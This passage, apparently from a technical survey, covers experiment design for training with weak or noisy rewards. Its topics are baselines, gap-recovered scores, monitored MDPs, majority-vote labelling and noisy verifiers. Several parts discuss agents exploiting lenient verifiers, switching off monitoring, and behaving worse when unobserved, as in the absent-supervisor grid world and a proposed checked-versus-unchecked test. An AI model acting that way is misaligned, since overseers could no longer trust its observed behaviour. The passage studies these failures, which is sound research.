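| Random rewards | 48% |
| Labelled data only | 55% |
| Weak supervision | 64% |
| Full supervision | 70% |

Without a score for the **untrained model**, we can't tell how much of the 64% was there before training. Its prompt and sampling settings should match those used for the trained models, because a careless test of the starting model makes any training look good. Rahman and colleagues list underreported baselines as one reason results in this area conflict.

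The **labelled-data-only** run uses just the questions whose true reward the agent sees and ignores the rest. Amodei and colleagues suggested it as the baseline for semi-supervised reinforcement learning and expected it to learn very slowly. With language models it can be a serious rival, as the results from 8 questions suggest. If it is missing, a method may get credit for learning from unlabelled questions when a handful of labels did all the work. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) turns this comparison into a ratio, the excess error of the labels-only model divided by that of the weakly supervised model. Taking 100% as the best possible score, the ratio in the table is 45 ÷ 36 = 1.25. Below 1, the experimenter would do better to train on the labels and drop the weak supervision. (A study that corrupts every reward has no clean labels to set aside, so it cannot include this run.)

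The **full-supervision** run shows what the same training achieves when every reward is the true reward. If it also stalls at 64%, the task or the training method is the bottleneck and the weak reward did no measurable harm. The two runs must differ only in the reward. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one kind of data and tested them on another. Its best method scored 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for the second kind, but only 0.23 points below one trained on correct labels for the first, so nearly all of the 5.45-point gap came from the change in data rather than the weak labels.

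The **random-reward** control assigns rewards by chance and keeps everything else the same. Experimenters include it because training can raise a language model's score even when the reward carries no information about the answers. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards improved a Qwen maths model by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without this control, an experimenter might have credited a weak reward with most of that gain. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a run that rewards any answer in the requested format, right or wrong, because some of the early improvement may come from the model learning where to put its answer.

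Every run should be repeated with several random seeds, the starting values that determine the chance events in training. Leike and colleagues trained each grid-world agent with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter because one of their algorithms was unstable. This was reasonable for showing that competent agents cheat, but it would be a mistake in a study of whether bad rewards ruin training. In another experiment in the survey, training collapsed with 5 of 10 seeds, so dropping the worst quarter would have hidden about half of the failures.

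### Two ways to score the result

Christiano's 2016 essay proposed a simple score for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, *N* + 1000*F*, where *N* is the number of episodes and *F* is the number with labels. Lower scores are better, and one label counts as much as a thousand episodes. An agent that needs 20,000 episodes and 50 labels scores 20,000 + 50,000 = 70,000. An agent that needs 60,000 episodes and 5 labels scores 60,000 + 5,000 = 65,000, so it does better despite needing three times as many episodes.

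The comparison is fair only if both agents reach the same true reward, since an agent that learns nothing needs no labels. The result also depends on how many episodes a label is counted as. If a label were counted as fewer than about 889 episodes, the first agent would have the lower total. Reporting *N* and *F* separately lets readers apply their own conversion rate.

The other score fixes the amount of supervision and asks how much performance survives:

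performance gap recovered = (weak run − baseline) ÷ (full supervision − baseline)

The score comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a small model supervises a larger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three results needed to calculate it. The baseline is the small model's performance after training on correct labels. The weak result is the large model's performance after training on the small model's labels. The full-supervision result is the performance of a second copy of the large model trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as the copy trained on correct labels.

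Many experiments in reinforcement learning have no supervising model with a score of its own, so the experimenter has to choose another baseline. This choice can greatly change the result. The table uses the invented scores from above and adds a hypothetical supervisor that gets 60% of the questions right.

| Baseline | Calculation | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model (40%) | 24 ÷ 30 | 0.80 |
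| Random rewards (48%) | 16 ÷ 22 | 0.73 |
| Labelled data only (55%) | 9 ÷ 15 | 0.60 |
| Weak supervisor (60%) | 4 ÷ 10 | 0.40 |

The same run recovers 80% or 40% of the gap, depending on the baseline. For a method that claims to learn from unlabelled questions, the right baseline is training on the labelled data alone, because the 80% figure includes everything the model would have learned from the labels anyway. Scores from papers that use different baselines are not comparable unless the papers also report the raw results.

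The score becomes unreliable when full supervision barely helps. If the baseline were 55% and full supervision 57%, a weak run at 56% would recover half of the gap, but a one-point measurement error could change that to none or all of it. This is another reason to choose a task like the arithmetic one, where correct rewards add 70 points. The score can also exceed 1. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the best weakly supervised method beat the model trained on correct labels by an average of 0.11 points on the original data.

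### What to log during training

Final scores show whether a weak reward did damage but give little information about how. Computing the training reward and the true reward on the same answers throughout training helps fill that gap. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a simple example using multiple-choice questions, some of which contain a hint. On those, the training reward is 1 if the model chooses the hinted answer, and the true reward is 1 if it chooses the correct one. On tasks that need a language model as judge, the same judge scores both rewards wherever they must be directly comparable, because a difference between judges could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between rewards.

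The two averages are not enough, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right, and the verifier rejects 100 right answers and accepts 100 wrong ones. Both rewards average 0.5, although a fifth of the individual rewards are wrong. The log should therefore include the false positive and false negative rates as well. The four numbers have to satisfy an equation, which makes a useful check on the code:

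training reward = true reward × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true reward) × false positive rate

In the example, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The verifier's error rates have to be measured on the agent's current answers, because rates measured before training can be badly out of date within a few dozen updates. When Egashira and colleagues let their verifier accept answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Error rates can also differ widely between models, even without any training against the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one.

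These measurements can take little extra computation. Egashira and colleagues calculated their figures from the 256 answers that the model already produced at each training step, four for each of 64 questions. Because the model saw each question only once, its training answers were also a fair test. Wrong answers become scarce as the model improves, however. At 90% accuracy, only about 26 of the 256 are wrong, and accepting one more of them raises the false positive rate by almost four percentage points. Averaging over several steps gives a steadier figure.

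Logging the true reward also makes it tempting to use. Stopping training when the true reward peaks, or choosing settings that raise the peak, gives the agent supervision that the experiment is supposed to withhold. A developer with only the weak reward would see the training score still rising and have no reason to stop. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report results for both the final model and the best one. The final model is the fairer measure of what weak supervision achieves, provided the experimenter fixed the length of training in advance.

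## Showing the reward less often

In these experiments, an agent acts in every episode but sees its reward in only some of them, such as one in ten. The experiments differ in who chooses the episodes where the reward is shown and in what the agent can learn from the others.

### Random and active labelling

When episodes are chosen at random for labelling, they are a fair sample of everything the agent does. If 140 of 200 labelled answers are right, the experimenter can estimate that about 70% of all the agent's answers are right, with a standard error of roughly three percentage points.

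Under active labelling, the agent or a separate program chooses which episodes to label. This can teach the agent more than labelling at random, just as a pupil usually learns more from a tutor by asking about difficult problems than about random ones. But the labelled episodes no longer represent the rest. If the program sends the hardest questions for labelling, accuracy on them will be low however well the model does elsewhere, so the experimenter needs a separate random sample to measure performance.

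Some experiments fix the number of labels, and others penalize the agent for each one. An experimenter can also alternate between a flawed verifier and a true one, so that the true reward is rare and the agent otherwise receives rewards that may be wrong.

### What an unlabelled episode can teach

A robot that waters house plants might get its reward from an owner who is often out. It can use the unsupervised hours in at least three ways.

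The robot can **predict the missing reward**. It learns from the hours when the owner was home that watering a dry plant earns a point and watering a wet one loses a point. It then fills in the rewards it did not see and trains on them.

The robot can also **improve its model of the environment**. The soil dries at the same rate and the same route leads to the kitchen whether or not anyone is watching. The robot can learn these facts from every hour and save the labels for learning what the owner wants. Amodei and colleagues suggested both approaches in 2016.

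Finally, it can **assign a pseudo-label** and score its own attempts against it. Most work on language models uses this method. A model of the environment helps little when an episode is one question and one answer, because nothing happens between the two that the model could learn to predict.

### Early experiments

Krueger, Leike and colleagues studied the active version in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent sees a reward only if it accepts a penalty, so it has to weigh the penalty against how much the information could improve its later choices. Calculating the value of that information exactly is intractable even when the agent only chooses among a few slot machines, so they compared rules of thumb.

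In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn and colleagues (2017) gave agents a reward in some settings but not in others. They trained a policy where the reward was available, then used its behaviour there as a demonstration to infer a reward for the other settings.

Christiano's 2017 work on human comparisons is the best-known case of predicting the reward. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. The Atari agents used 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. The team sent people the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, a simple form of active labelling, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

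### A separate process that hides the reward

Penalizing an agent for each reward it observes is a narrow model of supervision, because rewards can also go unseen when an owner is out or a sensor covers only one room. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general framework. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards.

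At each step the agent takes an action in the environment and an action towards the monitor, such as asking for feedback. The environment always produces a reward, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent receives either the true number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". Its goal is to maximise

total reward = environment rewards, seen or unseen + monitor rewards

Rewards the agent doesn't see count as much as the ones it does. If the owner leaves, the task doesn't change, and the owner would still give the same rewards if present. This is the 2016 definition of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, except that the agent's actions can also affect which rewards it sees.

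*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor. A small coin lies at the left end, next to the agent's starting place, and a large coin at the far right. A button turns on monitoring, which carries a penalty at every step, and the agent sees a coin's value only while monitoring is on. The table uses reward values from the paper's experiments (0.1 and 1 for the coins, and a penalty of 0.2 per monitored step), but the count of five monitored steps is invented.

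| Policy | Coin | Monitoring cost | Total | Does the agent see the coin's value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left coin, monitoring off | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Right coin, monitoring off | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Right coin, monitoring on for five steps | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |

The best policy collects the large coin and never touches the button, but the agent has to follow the worst policy in the table before it can find this out.

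Many exploration methods fail here because they rely on optimism. They give every untried action a high estimated value and lower the estimate when the agent sees a smaller reward. With monitoring off, the agent sees no reward, so the estimates for both coins stay inflated and it picks up the nearer one forever.

Parisi and colleagues solve this by separating exploration from any estimate of reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each combined state of the environment and monitor. It then finds the state and action with the lowest count and divides the logarithm of the elapsed steps by that count. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries the action. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. With a threshold of 1, an agent a million steps into training would explore only if it had tried some action in some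 state fewer than 14 times. In small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, this was the only method tested that found the best policy in the great majority of runs.

The team proves that the agent eventually behaves optimally if it can get from any situation to any other, every environment reward is visible under some circumstances, and the monitor is truthful, meaning that it may hide a reward but never misreport one. The truthfulness condition excludes the broken sensors that Everitt and colleagues studied, so the guarantee does not cover supervision that is both rare and wrong.

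The corridor also shows why an agent that avoids supervision is hard to interpret. Here, leaving monitoring off is the right choice and harms nobody, because the agent still does the task. An agent that turned monitoring off to neglect the task would press the same buttons. An experimenter can distinguish the two agents only by computing the rewards they did not see.

### When some rewards are never visible

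An agent may never see some rewards, for example because its supervisor never works evenings or a sensor never reaches one corner of a room. If even one reward is permanently hidden, no method can guarantee the best policy, because the agent cannot tell whether that reward is high or low.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) instead look for the policy that is best in the worst world consistent with what the agent could ever observe, which is the one where each permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. Suppose an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which may be another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent should assume the hidden thing is a snake and take the gold, even if the chest is really there.

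A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen, will avoid some that it could have observed with a little effort. The team's algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, the agent maximises reward under this pessimistic assumption. In the other, it ignores reward and tries to observe something new, and these episodes become rarer as training goes on. Throughout, the agent uses every step to learn how the environment changes, but it learns rewards only from the steps where it sees them.

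Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within a chosen tolerance ε of this cautious optimum on all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic terms, the number is proportional to

(states × actions × episode length) ÷ (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If that chance falls from 100% to 5%, the bound grows twentyfold, and in a simpler setting the team shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. The rest of the formula is too loose for planning an experiment. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100,000, and the team tuned the algorithm's settings by hand.

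Kazemipour and colleagues tested their algorithm in a grid with a treasure chest, a snake, some squares whose rewards are never visible, and a button that turns monitoring on. In the hardest version, the agent saw rewards only 5% of the time even with monitoring on. It still learned to avoid the hidden squares, reach the chest, and switch monitoring off if it was on at the start. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps needed by about 30%. Parisi's earlier algorithm kept visiting the hidden squares because it never saw rewards there that could correct its random starting values. The researchers note that low starting values would have fixed this. The new algorithm did better than Parisi's on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about as well on the other five.

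In this grid, the hidden squares carried a penalty of 10 points, so assuming the worst was correct. If they had held treasure, the same policy would still have satisfied the guarantee but missed all the treasure.

### Guessing from similar situations

The plant-watering robot shows how much pessimism can hurt an agent's performance. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) put it in a ten-by-ten room with eight plants. Watering a dry plant earns 1 point, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. The previous algorithms keep a table of every state, which would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> entries here, so the agent uses neural networks that treat similar situations alike.

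In their first experiment, the agent could ask to see its reward at a cost of 0.2 per step. They compared three ways of handling a reward it did not see:

| Treatment of an unseen reward | What the agent learned about asking |
|---|---|
| Predict it with a reward model | Stopped asking early in training |
| Count it as zero | Asked at every step |
| Leave the step out of training | Asked whenever it watered a plant |

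Only the first approach reached the best policy. If unseen rewards count as zero, watering a dry plant seems to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it, so the agent accepts the 0.2 penalty for supervision it no longer needs. The mistake is easy to make in code, since a missing value often defaults to zero.

The second experiment monitored only the left half of the room. The task is unsolvable by the earlier definitions, because the agent cannot tell from its observations whether it should water the plants on the right. A policy that assumed the worst would avoid the right half. The agent with the reward model watered the plants on both sides and earned almost the same true reward on each side.

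Then the team added four cacti to the unmonitored half, and the agent lost a point each time it watered one. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, even though they looked different in its input. It had never seen a cactus with monitoring on, so its training gave it no evidence that the difference mattered. Its correct guess about the right-hand plants therefore failed for the cacti.

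Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried to make the agent more careful by training 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where training data is plentiful and may disagree elsewhere. Two cautious agents each sample ten of the models. One maximises the average over the five that predict the lowest reward, and the other considers only the lowest one. The monitored half contained plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had unfamiliar kinds of plants. An agent with a single reward model watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, nearly as often as the ordinary plants there. Both cautious agents cut this by about 80% and watered the ordinary plants in the unmonitored half slightly more often than the single-model agent did.

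The average of four for the unfamiliar kind is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8), and the ordinary agent hardly ever watered the other unfamiliar kinds anyway. The experiment also measures how often the agent watered the new plants but not whether they needed water, so it can't show whether caution helped, as it would with a cactus, or hurt, as it would with a fern. The team did not run the cautious agents in the previous room, where the agent had no monitored cactus from which to learn that some plants should stay dry.

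### Language models with a few labelled questions

A language model similarly lacks a reward signal on questions without answer keys. Yang and colleagues built TraPO to decide which of the model's guesses on those questions are safe to train on.

For each labelled question, TraPO records the share of the model's answers that are correct in each pass through the data. For an unlabelled question, it records the share that agree with the majority vote, so every question has a learning curve. TraPO first trains on the labelled questions alone, then adds the unlabelled questions whose curves most resemble the average labelled curve, using the majority vote as their pseudo-label. The idea is that if the model is really learning to answer an unlabelled question, its answers should improve in the same way as they do on labelled questions.

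The table gives average scores on six maths tests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths.

| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 19.0 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, all majority votes used | 39.2 |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, model's confidence as reward | 40.0 |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 |
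| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled + 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 |

Simply mixing the two kinds of question hardly helped. Compared with training on the 1,000 labels alone, the best naive mixture gained 0.6 points, majority voting lost 0.2, and TraPO gained 3.2. Training with 4,000 labels gained 3.7 points, so TraPO achieved 86% of that gain and the best naive mixture achieved 16%.

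The headline result, that 4,000 labels matched 45,000, is less informative. The difference of 0.1 points is effectively a tie, and TraPO scored lower on two of the six tests. More importantly, training on the 4,000 labels alone scored 43.1, so the other 41,000 added only 2.4 points. When extra labels help this little, replacing them with guesses is a fairly easy test. TraPO had a clearer lead on three tests outside maths, averaging 59.7 against 57.3 for the run with 45,000 labels.

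Yang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the cactus experiment, with 1,000 labelled maths questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. Training on the majority-vote answer to every unlabelled question gave an average maths score of 35.2, well below the 39.4 from the 1,000 maths labels alone. TraPO, which filters the votes, scored 41.0, compared with 41.9 when all 2,000 questions had labels. Filtering therefore worked despite a change of subject that made the unfiltered votes harmful.

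### Choosing which questions to label

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) proposes CARE, a method that, unlike TraPO, chooses which questions to label. Training on majority votes alone tends to collapse because each update makes a popular wrong answer more popular. The most useful labels are therefore probably those that correct the most damaging votes.

CARE measures the damage by comparing the advantages computed from the majority vote with those computed from the correct answer. When a model answers 7, 7, 7 and 9, the majority vote is 7 and the advantages computed from it are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73.

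| Correct answer | Correct advantages | Distance from the vote's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 0 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | 4 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. A label adds nothing when the majority vote is right, and it helps most when some of the model's answers are right but a wrong answer wins the vote, because training on the vote would then push the model away from the right answer. When none of the answers is right, a label only prevents the harm of training on a wrong one.

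Calculating this distance requires the label, so CARE uses a network to estimate it. A separate small network predicts how likely the majority vote is to be right from the model's internal activations, the lengths of the answers and the spread of the votes. In the main experiment, CARE trains on the quarter of questions with the votes predicted to be most reliable, using the vote as the label and giving less weight to less certain votes. From the rest, it obtains labels for the questions with the largest estimated distances, up to a budget of 20%, and discards the others, which make up more than half of each batch.

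The next table shows a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six maths tests and the performance gap recovered from two baselines.

| Run | Average score | Gap recovered from untrained model | Gap recovered from majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.72 | 0% | – |
| Majority votes alone | 32.03 | 66% | 0% |
| 20% random labels, votes for the rest | 32.15 | 66% | 1% |
| 20% labels by true distance, votes for the rest | 34.95 | 77% | 32% |
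| CARE | 37.07 | 85% | 55% |
| Full supervision | 41.14 | 100% | 100% |

Majority votes recovered two thirds of the gap without any labels, and labelling a random fifth of the questions added almost nothing to that. CARE recovered about half of what full supervision would have added over majority votes. Two standard forms of active labelling did little better than choosing questions at random. Labelling the questions on which answers varied most gave 31.54, and labelling those on which the model assigned its answers the lowest probability gave 32.74.

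The run in the fourth row of the table chose its labels using the true distances, which no real method could know, and still scored two points lower than CARE. It kept the majority votes on all the other questions, whereas CARE discarded the doubtful ones, so discarding probably accounts for a good part of CARE's advantage. The four comparison methods all improved when retrained on their labelled questions alone, but CARE still beat most of these versions. CARE's other parts seem to matter too, because its scores fell when it labelled doubtful questions at random and when it stopped using the reliable votes.

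An experimenter comparing active and random labelling should therefore treat the unlabelled questions the same way in both runs, or include versions of both that discard them. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from discarding questions can be mistaken for one that comes from choosing which questions to label.

Bad votes did even more damage on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 12.42 to 9.35 with majority votes alone, and to 10.54 with 20% random labels. CARE reached 90.96, close to the 92.71 of full supervision. CARE also matched full supervision on maths with a model from a second family, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, scoring 30.07 against 30.06.

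Two details of how the study counts labels favour these methods. Training passes through the data twice, and the budget limits labels to 20% of the questions seen, counting repeats, so the labels could cover up to 40% of the distinct questions. The study also defines its goal as the score of the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from training, and identifying that checkpoint requires correct answers that the budget does not include.

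### Results from a shared framework

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind TraPO, compares several of these methods using the same software. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on difficult maths questions. With labels for 10% of the questions, TraPO averaged 43.8 on the maths tests, compared with 46.7 for full supervision and 42.7 for majority voting without labels. TraPO's advantage over majority voting was therefore about one point, a much weaker result than in the original study.

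A newer method, GeoMin, reached 47.9 and beat full supervision. GeoMin uses labelled questions to learn how the model's internal activations differ between right and wrong answers. It then keeps an unlabelled question if the activations for its majority and minority answers differ in the same way. The comparison doesn't include a run on the labelled tenth alone, so how much of GeoMin's score came from the unlabelled questions is unknown.

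*DE-Venus* includes that run in a commercial test, in which a model assigned credit limits to loan applicants. The team had 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and set the score from the labelled cases alone to 100. Adding the unlabelled cases with plain majority voting lowered the score to 97, as did rewarding the model's confidence. TraPO raised it to 111 and GeoMin to 114. The company withheld the underlying scores, so these figures show whether each method raised or lowered performance, but not how accurate any of the models were.

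The framework also supports active labelling. In another maths experiment, a method called PivotTrace ranked questions by how often the model's reasoning seemed to change course, a sign that the model found them hard. The team labelled the top 29.3%, discarded the bottom 42.1% and trained on the middle without labels. The model scored 0.3 points higher than with full supervision on all the data. It also scored 0.6 points higher than when the team kept the easy questions, so part of the benefit came from leaving questions out, as with CARE.

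### Conduct on the episodes nobody labels

All three language-model studies measure accuracy on maths, logic or similar tasks. Nothing in a question reveals whether it has a label, so the models cannot behave well only on labelled questions. These designs therefore cannot produce the failure that the 2016 definition was meant to catch, in which an agent works properly only when it will see its reward. TraPO's report does track accuracy on labelled and unlabelled training questions separately, but a difference between them would reflect what the model had learned, not a choice to behave worse when it expected no reward.

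The plant-watering robot comes closer, since its input includes whether monitoring is on, and the experimenters computed its true reward in both halves of the room. But the design favours good conduct because the reward model's input includes the room and the action but not the monitoring signal, so it cannot learn that watering matters only under observation. In the absent supervisor grid world, by contrast, the visible penalty disappeared when the supervisor was absent, and agents learned to take the shortcut. Whether an agent misbehaves when unobserved may depend heavily on whether the training code treats an unseen penalty as missing or as zero.

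A language-model experiment could test this on a task with a tempting shortcut by adding a line to each prompt saying whether the answer will be checked. The experimenter would assign the line at random, withhold the reward on unchecked prompts, and compute the true reward for both groups. Suppose the model does the task properly on 90% of checked prompts and 60% of unchecked ones. If one prompt in ten is checked, the overall rate is 63%, but measuring only the checked prompts would give 90%. The assignment needs to be random because active labelling would send the harder questions for checking, and the difference in difficulty could then hide or mimic a difference in behaviour.

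## Making the reward wrong at random

An experimenter can also give the agent a reward for every answer but make some of those rewards wrong. In the simplest version, a program computes the true reward and then randomly flips it some of the time, turning a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. These errors are random because the chance of a flip depends only on whether the answer is right.

### How much information is left

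Suppose the verifier rewards wrong answers with probability *a* (its false positive rate) and rejects right answers with probability *b* (its false negative rate). A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average, and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, right answers get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, so *J* is 0.5. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. A verifier that decides by coin toss or accepts everything has a *J* of 0, because it rewards right and wrong answers equally often. If *J* is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones. Statisticians call *J* Youden's index.

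*J* is more informative than the verifier's accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but gives the model no training signal.

To see what *J* does to training, let *s* be the share of the model's answers that are right. The average reward is *a* + *Js*. Subtracting it from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the average advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

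right answers: (1 − *b*) − (*a* + *Js*) = *J*(1 − *s*)

wrong answers: *a* − (*a* + *Js*) = −*Js*

If *s* is 0.4, a perfect verifier gives right answers +0.6 and wrong ones −0.4. The verifier with a *J* of 0.5 gives them +0.3 and −0.2, so it pushes the model in the same direction, but half as hard.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, including the erroneous ones. The average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers becomes *J*/σ, where σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and *q* is the average reward, *a* + *Js*. Since σ is positive, the sign of *J* still determines the direction of the update.

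### Slower learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction about the whole course of training. If *p* is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, then in the simplest version of their model *p* changes at a rate proportional to

−(*J*/σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

When *J* is above zero, *p* falls until nearly every answer is right. When *J* is zero, the expression is zero and the model only drifts by chance. When *J* is below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as *J* is positive, then, errors slow training without changing where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". Their rule of thumb is that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

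Their own formulas imply that eliminating the last wrong answers takes much longer than that. With correct rewards, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of steps, so cutting it by a factor of 100 takes 10 times as many steps. With any false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same cut takes 100 times as many. When almost every answer is right, correct rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. False negatives keep the standard deviation large, so those differences are magnified less.

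The prediction assumes that the errors are random and that the model sometimes gets the question right. It also assumes large groups, small updates, answers freshly sampled from the current model, and a long enough training run. Even then, the equation describes only a question the model trains on and gives no guarantee about new ones.

It also leaves out the KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a penalty of fixed strength, random errors lower the final accuracy. The errors weaken the pull of the reward but not the penalty's pull back towards the starting model, so the two balance closer to that model. Rad and colleagues get the same result when they add the penalty to their equation, so random errors then affect where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

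### Tests at different values of *J*

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verdict on each answer independently, used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

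| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the collapse in the last row is larger than the theory predicts. The formula gives a pull there only about a fifteenth as strong as a perfect verifier's. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, more of its answers ran past the length limit and automatically earned 0, which would have pushed *J* down further. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

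The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict slower progress with false negatives. The gap *J*/σ explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with false negatives alone, when rewards are rare but go only to correct answers. It is 0.68 with false positives alone, when most rewards go to wrong answers. Small groups reduce this advantage. If every problem were equally hard, about 73% of groups of eight would get no reward under the false-negative verifier and so provide no training signal. Its average push would then be only about 25% stronger than the false-positive verifier's.

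By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once the model is right more than half the time. That may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more damage in its experiments with two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The same study tested whether extra computation makes up for a poor verifier. Sampling more answers per question brought sharply diminishing returns, and the accuracy gap persisted. This counts against the idea that extra computation can make up for a bad verifier, although the theory's prediction is about more training steps, not more answers per step.

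Gupta and Joshi report greater tolerance in work by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards on a fraction of the questions. If a verifier flips both kinds of verdict at the same rate *e*, *J* is 1 − 2*e*, so flipping 40% reduces *J* to 0.2. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, which was 95% of the gain it made when trained on correct rewards, where it reached 75.85%. The model learned nothing when 50% of the rewards were flipped, which makes *J* zero.

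A Llama model of similar size collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *J* is therefore a poor guide to how much error a particular model will tolerate, which probably also depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Whole groups and single answers

Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together, which is a mild kind of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared this with flipping the reward for each answer separately in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 answers to each. The reward was the share of three tests that an answer passed, and a flip reversed the result of all three. The table shows the average true reward on 90 other problems at the end of training.

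| Flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 | 0.609 |
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 10% of groups | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| 10% of single answers | 0.863 | 0.835 |

*J* is 0.8 in both noisy runs, so it cannot explain the difference. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, with advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Flipping all four rewards reverses every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantages are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct ones, and their proportions within the group stay the same. If every answer is wrong, flipping the group changes 0, 0, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1, and the model still learns nothing from it.

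A single flip in an all-wrong group instead gives one wrong answer a large advantage, +3.87 in a group of 16. Single flips also affect more groups. At a flip rate of 10%, about 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one.

The evidence on single flips comes from only three training runs, two for Qwen and one for GLM4. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found that single flips did less harm, using a 1-billion-parameter model and groups of eight on GSM8K. With 10% of single verdicts flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from correct rewards. With 30% flipped, the figures were 61% and 83%, but these were measured earlier in training and on different questions.

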